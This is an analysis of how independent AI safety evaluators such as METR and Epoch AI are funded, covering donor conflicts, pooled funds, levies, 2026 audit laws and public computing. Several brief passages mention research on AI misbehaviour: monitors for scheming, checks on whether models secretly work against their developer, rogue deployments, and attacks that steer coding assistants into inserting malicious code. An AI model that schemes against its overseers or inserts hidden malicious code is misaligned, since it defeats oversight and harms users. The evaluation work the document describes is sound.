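METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Readers can judge a disclosed conflict only if METR publishes enough detail. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its confidentiality policy covers information about funding and its relationships with developers, which it sorts into six levels, from public to restricted. Some donors may have good reasons for privacy, but if a large gift were anonymous, readers would have to rely on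 METR's judgement about whether there was a conflict.

METR still gets model access and free tokens from developers, so refusing their money removes only part of its dependence on them. For instance, METR has acknowledged that it set a fairly high bar for contesting the redactions companies wanted in the Frontier Risk Report.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, a new kind of work that will show the difference between the two ways of paying. Anthropic will pay directly for staff from Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. CNBC reported that METR and other nonprofits are discussing a trial of a similar arrangement at their own expense.

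### Epoch AI's mixture of grants and paid work

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, builds benchmarks and tests models. Most of its income comes from donors, but it also works for developers under contract. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the date and size of nearly every donation of $70,000 or more, which is much more detail than METR discloses.

| Donor | Listed grants | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
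| Coefficient Giving | June 2022: $1,960,000; February 2023: $188,558; April 2023: $6,922,565; April 2024: $4,132,488; March 2025: $70,000; April 2025: $8,500,000; March 2026: $2,740,000; July 2026: $600,000; October 2026: $22,732,096 | $47,845,707 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | May 2026: $195,000; October 2026: $451,000 | $646,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | January 2025 | $600,000 |
| Likith Govindaiah | January 2025 | $400,000 |
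| Leopold Aschenbrenner | January 2025 | $200,000 |
| Sentinel Bio | September 2024: $80,000; September 2025: $85,000 | $165,000 |
| Carl Shulman | March 2023 | $100,000 |
| Girish Sastry | December 2025 | $100,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | December 2025 | Not given |
| Total | | $50,056,707 |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, provided about 96% of the listed money. Its October 2026 grant alone accounts for 45%.

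Epoch also lists its main collaborations and consultations, though it may leave out those worth less than $30,000.

| Partner or client | Work |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Developing the FrontierMath benchmark (2024/25); auditing its data and building a verifier for a set of open problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Joint report (2024/25); model evaluations (2025); testing an AI "co-mathematician" (2026) |
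| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| Anthropic | Small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |
| Governments | Advice to Britain's DSIT (2024/25) and the EU AI Office (2026); a study of chip generations for ARIA (2025) |
| METR | Building a software engineering benchmark (2025) |
| Investors | Advice to Bridgewater's AIA Labs (2025/26); research for Sequoia Capital Global Equities (2025) |

Epoch does not publish its fees for this work, so readers cannot calculate how much of its income comes from OpenAI or any other developer.

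Before accepting a project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It also prefers work it can release publicly, with exceptions such as confidential advice to governments. Epoch doesn't promise to turn down every project that fails one of these criteria, but it makes a firmer commitment to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry.

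Epoch's approach to pricing is almost the opposite of METR's. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, to avoid subsidising its clients, and puts any profit back into its mission, mainly public research. This is fairer to donors, who presumably don't want to pay for OpenAI's research. But Epoch also loses more income if a client paying full price leaves.

METR charges developers nothing, so its donors pay for its evaluations. In the worked budget, donors or taxpayers would spend $558,000 on one test even if the developer supplied free tokens. People who think developers should pay will see this as a subsidy to some of the richest companies in the world. METR would probably answer that it does not work for the companies. Its president, Chris Painter, says it is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the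 US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

Epoch also invests some of its savings in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It does this to have more money if AI grows quickly, which is when its work would matter most. But it also profits a little when the companies it studies do well. Any one report probably has a tiny effect on those stocks, and Epoch has disclosed the policy, but an evaluator that wanted to avoid suspicion could hold other investments.

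### Reliance on a few large donors

Epoch would lose nearly all its listed grant money if Coefficient Giving stopped supporting it. Coefficient mostly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and has published a post arguing that AI safety needs more funders.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient has provided 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. The estimate may be about right, but the newsletter's handling of numbers is careless. The same figure, $336 million, appears both as Coefficient's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011.

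METR relies less on Coefficient, which isn't among the supporters it names. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Coefficient in 2022, according to the newsletter. But METR and Coefficient are still connected through Canary, a programme METR shares with RAND. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* records a three-year, $10 million grant from Coefficient to RAND for the programme.

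Dependence on a large donor creates different pressures from dependence on a developer. Coefficient has no model to release, so it loses nothing directly if a report delays one of OpenAI's products. But its influence might push evaluators towards alarming findings. Evaluators would know that a grantmaker that spends heavily on preventing AI disasters might lose interest in them if they kept finding little danger.

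METR's record doesn't suggest that it exaggerates to please worried donors. In its trial with programmers, AI tools appeared less useful than their users believed, and it reported that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment. But METR gets its money from many sources, so its record is weak evidence of how an evaluator would behave if one grantmaker provided almost all of its funding.

### Donors who own part of the companies

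Some donors have invested in the companies under test. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He has donated directly to Epoch and backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought money to both Epoch and METR. Anthropic also named Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the investors in that round. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which supports both evaluators. These investors may have sold or given away their shares since then, but neither METR nor Epoch discloses its donors' holdings on its funding page.

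The Jane Street donors are a less certain case. Anthropic listed the trading firm among the investors in its September 2025 funding round. Jane Street's senior staff own the firm, so any donor among the owners would benefit indirectly if Anthropic became more valuable. METR credits "individuals from Jane Street", not the firm, and doesn't say whether any of them are owners.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. Xataka's profile of METR, *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*, mentions the marriage and several METR donors' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give. The family tie matters more for Epoch than for METR, because Coefficient pays for most of Epoch's work. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's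 job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned METR's independence because its staff and funders have links to Anthropic. There is no evidence that METR acts on Anthropic's instructions, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). But METR's staff know who supports them, and they could be a little gentler with Anthropic, or a little harder on its rivals, without being asked.

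SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices and now has a testing contract with the EU AI Office, offers some evidence on whether donor-funded evaluators are independent. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn is its main funder and that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, though it has also cut the company's score from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5. The ranking might reflect favouritism, or Anthropic may simply have had the best practices of a poor group. SaferAI publishes its rating method, so readers can check whether it applied the method evenly.

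METR's ban on employees' donations looks odd beside these cases. METR would turn down $100 from a junior engineer at Anthropic, but it accepts money recommended by a fund whose backer led an investment in Anthropic. METR may treat them differently because employees could be involved in giving it access or reviewing its drafts, while outside investors usually aren't. But if the concern is that donors profit from good results, a large investor has far more to gain than a junior engineer.

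METR could ask large donors to declare any direct stake in a developer it tests and then publish the answers. Refusing every donor with a stake would be harder. Many wealthy people own Google or Meta shares through ordinary investment funds, so a complete ban would exclude most people who can afford large gifts. A threshold, such as a direct holding worth more than $1 million, would catch the important cases.

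### Donors' choice of risks

A grantmaker can influence an evaluator by choosing which work to fund, even if it never changes a finding. Epoch has received restricted grants for computing, a data centre tracker and improvements to FrontierMath, and Sentinel Bio pays it to follow AI models used in biology. However, more than 90% of Coefficient's listed funding is unrestricted, as are the gifts METR receives through the donation platform every.org.

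Even donors who give general support choose organisations whose interests match their own. Many of METR's donors worry most about catastrophes, and METR works mainly on AI capabilities, monitoring and the risk of losing control of AI. Discrimination isn't one of its main areas of work, though the EU's testing tender has a separate share for it.

According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Coefficient expected to give away about $1 billion in 2026 and planned to look for gaps, recruit founders and help them start new organisations. It may therefore decide which evaluators exist as well as which ones grow. The founder of Coordinal Research, a safety project, complained that the field had "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He isn't neutral, because Coefficient had rejected his request for $1 million, but an evaluator with an unfashionable idea could easily have the same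 experience.

Other payers also have preferences, and theirs leave different gaps. OpenAI reported no outside tests of AI self-improvement in its system card for Astra, while METR plans to spend part of its $71 million on that subject. Donations seem most useful as a supplement, since they can pay for tests that neither developers nor governments want to commission. They would be a poor way to fund the whole field unless people with quite different concerns also started giving.

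### What happens when grants end

Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in with METR, shows how irregular donations can be. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The newsletter treats this as a sign of fragility, but Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and still had assets of $6.5 million, more than two years of spending at that rate. American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the first year, which makes the following years look worse than they are.

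Still, Redwood would eventually have had to find another donor or stop working. Evaluators also hire specialists and build tests that take years to develop, which is hard to do on short grants. Coordinal's founder described six-month grants during which he heard nothing from the grantmaker and lived partly on his own savings.

Contracts with developers also end, and Congress sets CAISI's budget one year at a time. Donations have an advantage over both, because an evaluator can save a large unrestricted gift for a bad year. At $15 million a year, METR's $71 million would last almost five years if donors pay everything they have promised and METR doesn't grow.

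An endowment would offer more security. An evaluator that spent 4% of its endowment each year would need $375 million to support the same $15 million budget indefinitely. That is about 1% of what the Anthropic co-founders' pledge might be worth, but METR's own rule prevents it from asking them for money.

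## The view that developers should pay but not choose the evaluator

Developers have far more money than the donors and governments that now pay for independent tests. Supporters of this view want to use that money without letting developers choose their own evaluators. They think payment does harm mainly because it makes the developer a customer. If a separate body awards the contracts, the evaluator has much less to gain by pleasing the developer.

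The idea is much older than AI. After a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV organisations, which now also inspect cars and medical devices. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies create something similar before a disaster happens. The paper cites Arthur Andersen as a warning. The accounting firm earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

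The boiler owners' association insured boilers as well as inspecting them, so one owner's neglect presumably cost the others money. AI developers lack that motive to want each other inspected. OpenAI doesn't pay for Google's accidents, though a bad enough accident could bring stricter laws for both.

In an appendix on "auditee pays" arrangements, Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may end up "rubber stamping". They list several alternatives, including levies, regulator-run pools, and payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. But they found little evidence on how well these work, so they recommend research without endorsing any of them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises the views of a speaker who put the principle as "auditees can pay but not select". He was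 most confident that any explicit policy would be better than drifting into weak standards and dependence on developers' money.

### How the money could reach the evaluator

In a pooled fund, several developers pay into an account that an independent nonprofit manages. The nonprofit decides which evaluators qualify and which methods they may use. When a model needs testing, the nonprofit picks an evaluator and pays it from the account. Koivula and Tlaie also propose giving evaluators a protected channel for reporting interference and punishing developers that retaliate.

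A levy makes payment compulsory. Legislators decide who pays and how much, an agency collects the money, and the agency or an independent body spends it. A developer that dislikes a report can't respond by leaving the scheme. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for far more auditing than exists today. The European Commission already chooses and pays its own experts, but with public money.

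A third body can also assign evaluators without holding any money. It keeps a list of qualified evaluators, excludes those with ties to the developer, and picks one by lot or by expertise. The developer then pays the evaluator a fee the body set in advance. Assignment can be combined with pooled funding, as in an experiment with factory pollution audits in India.

Rotation, which requires an evaluator to hand over to another after a set period, is a weaker measure because the developer may still choose each evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie point to similar rules for auditors of companies listed in Britain. An evaluator in its last year has no renewal to lose, and its successor may notice what it missed. But the successor has to learn how the developer works, and rotation requires several evaluators with the same skills, so it can't work for a cyber test that only one firm can run.

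The fifth mechanism lets developers choose and pay their auditors but has an overseer check the auditors' work. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An auditor that was lenient to avoid losing one client would then risk losing all of them. This works only if the overseer inspects enough audits to catch the lenient ones.

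An overseer would also need a way to describe how thorough an audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose:

- At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge only a particular system.
- At AAL-2, they see more non-public information and assess risks across the company. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
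- AAL-3 would require auditors to take still less on trust, but nobody can yet do it.
- AAL-4, which isn't feasible yet either, would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

If a fund bought only AAL-1 audits, developers would no longer control the fee, but auditors would still depend on the developers' own descriptions of their work.

If developers had to be insured, the insurer would choose the evaluator, and it would lose money if the evaluator were too lenient. Before covering a developer, the insurer would commission a test and use the result to set the premium. Suppose the insurer sells $1 billion of cover and expects a 1% chance each year of paying out all of it. Its expected loss is $10 million a year. If the $690,000 test in the worked budget led the developer to halve that risk, the insurer's expected loss would fall by $5 million a year.

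However, an insurer's losses are capped by the policy limit. If the limit were $1 billion, the insurer would lose the same amount whether an accident did $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, so it would spend too little on preventing the worst cases. Koivula and Tlaie accept that insurance is difficult when one failure could affect the whole world, and they want liability laws that make developers responsible for the harm they cause. Brundage and colleagues add that insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks, and call for a quick decision on those requests. Until governments decide, a developer may not know whether it has any cover.

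### What 0.05% of capital spending would raise

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on the development of general-purpose AI. They calculate contributions of $9.5 million to $50 million from capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, and compare them with what a large American company pays for its financial audit. But the spending figures they use seem to be each company's total capital spending, which includes more than AI development.

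In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to spend 77% more than the previous year's $410 billion. If they contributed 0.05% of the $725 billion, they would pay about $363 million in total, or an average of $91 million each.

This spending also covers data centres that run finished models for customers, ordinary cloud services and, at Amazon, warehouses. Companies don't normally report a separate figure for developing models, so the share that counts as AI development is unknown, and the smaller shares in this table are only illustrations. The last two columns use the worked budget's two prices for a single test.

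| Share counted as AI development | Yearly contribution from the four companies | Tests at $690,000 | Tests at about $1.9 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100%, as Koivula and Tlaie seem to assume | $363m | 525 | 193 |
| 50% | $181m | 262 | 96 |
| 25% | $91m | 131 | 48 |
| 10% | $36m | 52 | 19 |

Even the 10% share would raise more than three times CAISI's budget, and the 25% share would raise slightly more than UK AISI's. At either level, money would probably stop being the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that nonprofits and public institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff who specialise in testing frontier models. The fund would have to train more people before it could spend everything it collected.

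Capital spending is a poor basis for the charge, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, and rent isn't capital spending. Under this formula, Amazon would pay the charge on the data centres it builds, while Anthropic might pay very little for the models it trains in them. A charge on revenue would be easier to check and harder to avoid. At 0.05%, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay $10 million.

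The formula's advantage is that contributions grow with the industry. On the same assumptions, the four companies would have paid $205 million in 2025 and $363 million in 2026, while UK AISI's budget is to stay flat. But contributions would fall if companies cut their investment, so the fund would need reserves.

### The AI Safety Fund

The developers already have a small pool, the AI Safety Fund, which they set up in October 2023 with more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from donors including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn.

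The fund has made two rounds of grants, the first in 2024. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. SecureBio received money to build tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. Apollo Research is developing monitors for scheming, and Faculty is automating red-teaming for biological risks. The average grant was a little over $450,000, less than the cost of one test in the worked budget.

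These grants pay for research. None of the listed projects is an audit of a developer's unreleased model, so the fund hasn't tried the arrangement that Koivula and Tlaie propose. They want the Forum to provide the initial money for their assessment fund, perhaps by expanding the existing fund.

The fund has also become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, managed it at first, but the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The developers jointly control the Forum, which is a problem if the fund is supposed to pay people to examine them. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects aimed at urgent problems, so it seems to be winding the fund down rather than making it permanent.

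UK AISI's Alignment Project is another shared pool, but a public institute manages it. OpenAI committed $7.5 million, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic have also given support (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). This money also goes to research, but the project suggests that competing developers will pay into a government-run fund, at least when the recipients aren't testing the donors' models.

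### Who selects and who pays under the laws of 2026

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when it enacted SB 315 in July. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, but doesn't necessarily test a model.

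The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest and how it manages them, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish the fee. It also doesn't require developers to rotate auditors, so an auditor could work for the same developer every year and hope to keep the contract.

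California passed two weaker laws in September. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These organisations may accept payment from the company they assess "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result (statute text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Since evaluators don't publish their prices, the agency may struggle to judge what rate is reasonable. Each organisation must report yearly on changes in its funding that could affect its independence, which might gradually make the market easier to understand.

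Hiring one of these organisations is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. An audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from a model, though it doesn't settle the case. A developer might therefore want one for legal protection, which would give it a reason to pick an assessor likely to write a good report. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write standards for auditors, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final law has no such body.

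The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. An earlier draft, included in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited. The final law only stops them from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. It also bans audits by people whose financial or business ties would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, and the state can remove offenders from the register.

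The draft Great American AI Act takes a similar approach at the federal level. The government would license and oversee verification organisations, and developers would hire them, according to DLA Piper (2026).

| Law or pledge | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Developer |
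| California AB 1405 | Company under audit, from the state register | Normally the company; auditors pay a registration fee |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Developer, from licensed organisations | Presumably the developer |
| White House accord | Developer | Left open |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic pays Faculty; nonprofits use their own money |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | OpenAI | OpenAI generally offers compensation; METR refuses it |

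All of these arrangements let the developer choose the evaluator. The laws restrict who may do the work and how the fee may vary, which should prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but the evaluator still hopes to be hired again.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia presented an accord on AI safety. The companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and CNBC reported that it was still unclear how the evaluators would be funded, what access they would have and whom they would report to.

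Anthropic and OpenAI had already gone further. Earlier that month, Anthropic had promised to give its embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, whose parent, Accenture, was already a business partner. Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint business group in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture probably wouldn't meet that standard. If Faculty upset Anthropic, Accenture could lose much more than the evaluation fee.

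METR's arrangement with Anthropic avoids this problem because METR takes no fee. By mid-October, METR had a team of six with employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the access but doubted that six people could audit a frontier developer. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators with bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, whose members rotate. Bank examiners also work for regulators, so banks can't choose or dismiss them.

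According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI assessing whether its models might secretly work against it. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, which studies models' internal workings, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that also specialises in models' internal workings, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

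Whoever selects the evaluator can usually also limit what is evaluated. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed assessment was narrower. The newsletter's author thinks well of all four organisations but doesn't think the agreements keep Altman's promise. The pilots are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and nobody is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than oversight, and OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report the newsletter cites.

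Control over publication is also still in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to it. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but wasn't seeking approval of whole reports. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is fairly good on this point, because OpenAI can't demand that a finding be redacted just for being unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

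### Could developers capture the pool?

With a pooled fund, developers become customers of the fund instead of the evaluator. The fund's managers would know that developers paid their salaries, so they might choose evaluators who rarely caused developers trouble. A voluntary fund with four equal contributors would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

The pool should still be an improvement. If a developer withheld its contribution after a harsh report, the loss would be spread across every evaluator the fund supports, so the one that published the report would lose at most its share. The fund's managers could make favouritism easier to spot by publishing each assignment and the reason for it. If developers chose only a minority of the board, they couldn't direct its decisions without support from other members.

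A compulsory levy would stop developers from leaving, but it would give the government more influence. An administration that wanted to protect the industry could appoint a friendly board or lower the rate. This is a reasonable fear in the United States, given CAISI's recent history. A law could protect the board by giving its members long, overlapping terms and fixing the levy rate for several years.

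### Competition law

A common fund poses a legal risk because the companies paying into it compete with one another. At meetings about the fund, they could also discuss when to release their models or how little to pay for tests. A fund that bought most of the testing in the market could hold down evaluators' fees even if nobody intended it to. Koivula and Tlaie would reduce the legal risk by having an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. A levy would reduce it further, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement among themselves.

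Trade secrets cause a more practical problem, because an evaluator that a pool sent to several developers would learn confidential information about all of them. According to Reuters, measures under discussion for embedded evaluators include barring anyone from working inside more than one developer at a time. That rule would make sense for individual employees, but if it applied to whole organisations, a few developers could occupy most of the qualified evaluators and leave an assigning body with hardly any to choose from.

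### A tick-box trade

Making audits compulsory creates a market for cheap audits. If a fund pays a fixed fee and accepts any report that covers the required headings, an evaluator profits most by doing only the work needed to cover them. Brundage and colleagues share this concern and note that financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud.

The Illinois law is exposed to this problem because, in much of the audit, the auditor checks whether the developer followed a safety framework that the developer wrote. A company could pass easily by promising very little in its framework. According to Brundage and colleagues, such frameworks often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about safeguards.

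Their remedy is to let auditors set their own criteria and investigate problems they find along the way, with an overseer judging the quality of their work. This costs more than filling in a checklist. A harsh auditor and a mild one may also reach different conclusions about the same company, which is a reason for someone other than the company to choose the auditor.

### Slow standards

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, its representative told lawmakers that AI auditing lacked objective standards and that a register without them would lead to questionable audits. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses already depend on.

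The Chamber's concern about the science has merit. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure test results are informative about a model outside the settings in which researchers tested it. But waiting for better science would also be risky, because California's register may not open until January 2029 and developers release new models every few months.

A fund can choose evaluators before standards are finished. It could begin with the organisations that developers already trust, ask them to explain their methods, and raise the requirements as evaluators learn more. Eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to coordinate on standards, and the forum has published a first statement. But the fund's early choices would shape the profession, so it would need to stay open to new evaluators. Otherwise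 the forum's founding members could write rules that mainly suited themselves.

### Access for an evaluator the developer didn't choose

A developer that can't choose its evaluator may refuse to give that evaluator pre-release access. Pooling money can't solve this, because a fund can't buy access from an unwilling company. A voluntary fund could make access a condition of membership, but a developer that objected could leave.

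A law could require developers to grant this access. The Illinois bill already entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, while letting the developer impose security rules. From 2027, the bill also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a fee. Illinois could use a similar fee to pay for the audits and have a state agency assign the auditors. The state would still need to extend the audit to the models themselves, because the current audit mainly covers the company's compliance and controls.

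## The view that outside researchers need public computing resources

A levy or a pooled fund would pay for tests that somebody has decided to commission. University researchers can test things that neither developers nor public institutes have chosen to examine, and they can publish whatever they find. Supporters of public computing argue that governments should give these researchers computing power and access to models, because some have good questions but can't afford to run the experiments.

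NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes two projects of the kind that supporters of this view have in mind, both of which used computers from a public scheme. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette found that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code while the output still looked normal. Researchers at Cornell University built KnotGym, a simulated environment in which a model has to tie and untie knots. Models managed simple untying but did worse as the knots became more complex.

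Without public computing resources, academics soon run out of money. Kapoor and colleagues' comparison of nine models cost about $40,000, even with a single attempt per task. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, wants a permanent public resource so that a few big firms don't alone set the field's direction, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

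### The NAIRR pilot

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at universities, leads the main American scheme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Congress asked for a study of the idea in a 2020 law, and a task force delivered a plan in 2023. NSF started a pilot in January 2024 with 10 other federal agencies and 25 outside partners, under an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order, but the pilot continued and has grown to 13 other agencies and 28 outside partners, according to NSF.

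NAIRR gives researchers computing time, cloud credits, data, models and training. Some of the agencies' contributions are useful for evaluation. The Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer, NIST offered advice on testing, and the defence research agency DARPA offered tools for checking how well AI systems withstand attacks. Among the outside partners, NVIDIA promised $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing, and Microsoft promised $20 million in Azure cloud credits. IBM contributed safety benchmarks, and the industry consortium MLCommons opened its platform for testing AI systems.

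Reviewers chose the first 35 projects in 2024. NSF's director at the time, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said 50 had received positive reviews but NSF didn't have the resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. The next round added resources donated by companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, MeriTalk reported. Applications now go through a monthly allocation cycle instead of a grant competition, according to Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*. That should suit evaluators, who may need to start soon after a developer releases a model.

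By September 2026, the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects. NSF names "interpretability, security and trust" as one of NAIRR's four goals, but its two-year review doesn't give the number of projects on safety or evaluation. Of the five projects it highlights, two are the tests of coding assistants and knots, and a third helps researchers study how models work internally. The other two concern farm pests and cervical cancer treatment. NSF presumably picked these five to show variety, so they are a poor guide to the share of computing time that goes to evaluation.

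### Funding after the pilot

Congress gave the NAIRR pilot $30 million for fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ. That is three times CAISI's appropriation, but NAIRR has to serve every branch of science.

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, and NSF is now making NAIRR a permanent part of its research infrastructure, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). On 1 September, NSF announced an operations centre run by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the award is worth $35 million over five years. The centre will run a single national portal, train and support users, and coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that supply the resources.

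None of the $35 million will buy computers or pay for research, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The centre can make existing machines easier to use, but NAIRR will need other money to expand. NAIRR's prospects depend partly on NSF's budget for fiscal 2027, which the White House wants to cut by more than half.

| | Earlier budget | Request for fiscal 2027 | House committee's bill |
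| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSF as a whole | $8.75bn (2026) | $3.96bn | $7.0bn |
| AI across NSF | $965m (2025) | $655m | Not given |
| NSF's computing directorate | $933m (2025) | $346m | Not given |
| Infrastructure within that directorate | $136m (2025) | $96m | Not given |

The request comes from NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), and the House figure comes from COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026). NSF's request would cut computing infrastructure by 29% and the directorate's research by 68%, so NAIRR would probably lose less than the scientists who use it. In its plans for AI spending, NSF promises to move NAIRR beyond the pilot stage but gives no dollar amount. The House committee also wants NSF to prioritize AI, which may protect NAIRR if Congress settles on a smaller cut.

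Free computing time doesn't pay a researcher's salary. Since April 2025, NSF has terminated many grants that the Department of Government Efficiency considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Some concerned deepfake detection, according to Government Executive. A researcher who loses a grant this way could still be entitled to supercomputer time but have nobody to run the experiments. Academics who rely on public money are therefore exposed to political decisions much as CAISI is, though the government can't tell a university to stop publishing as easily as it can tell one of its own offices.

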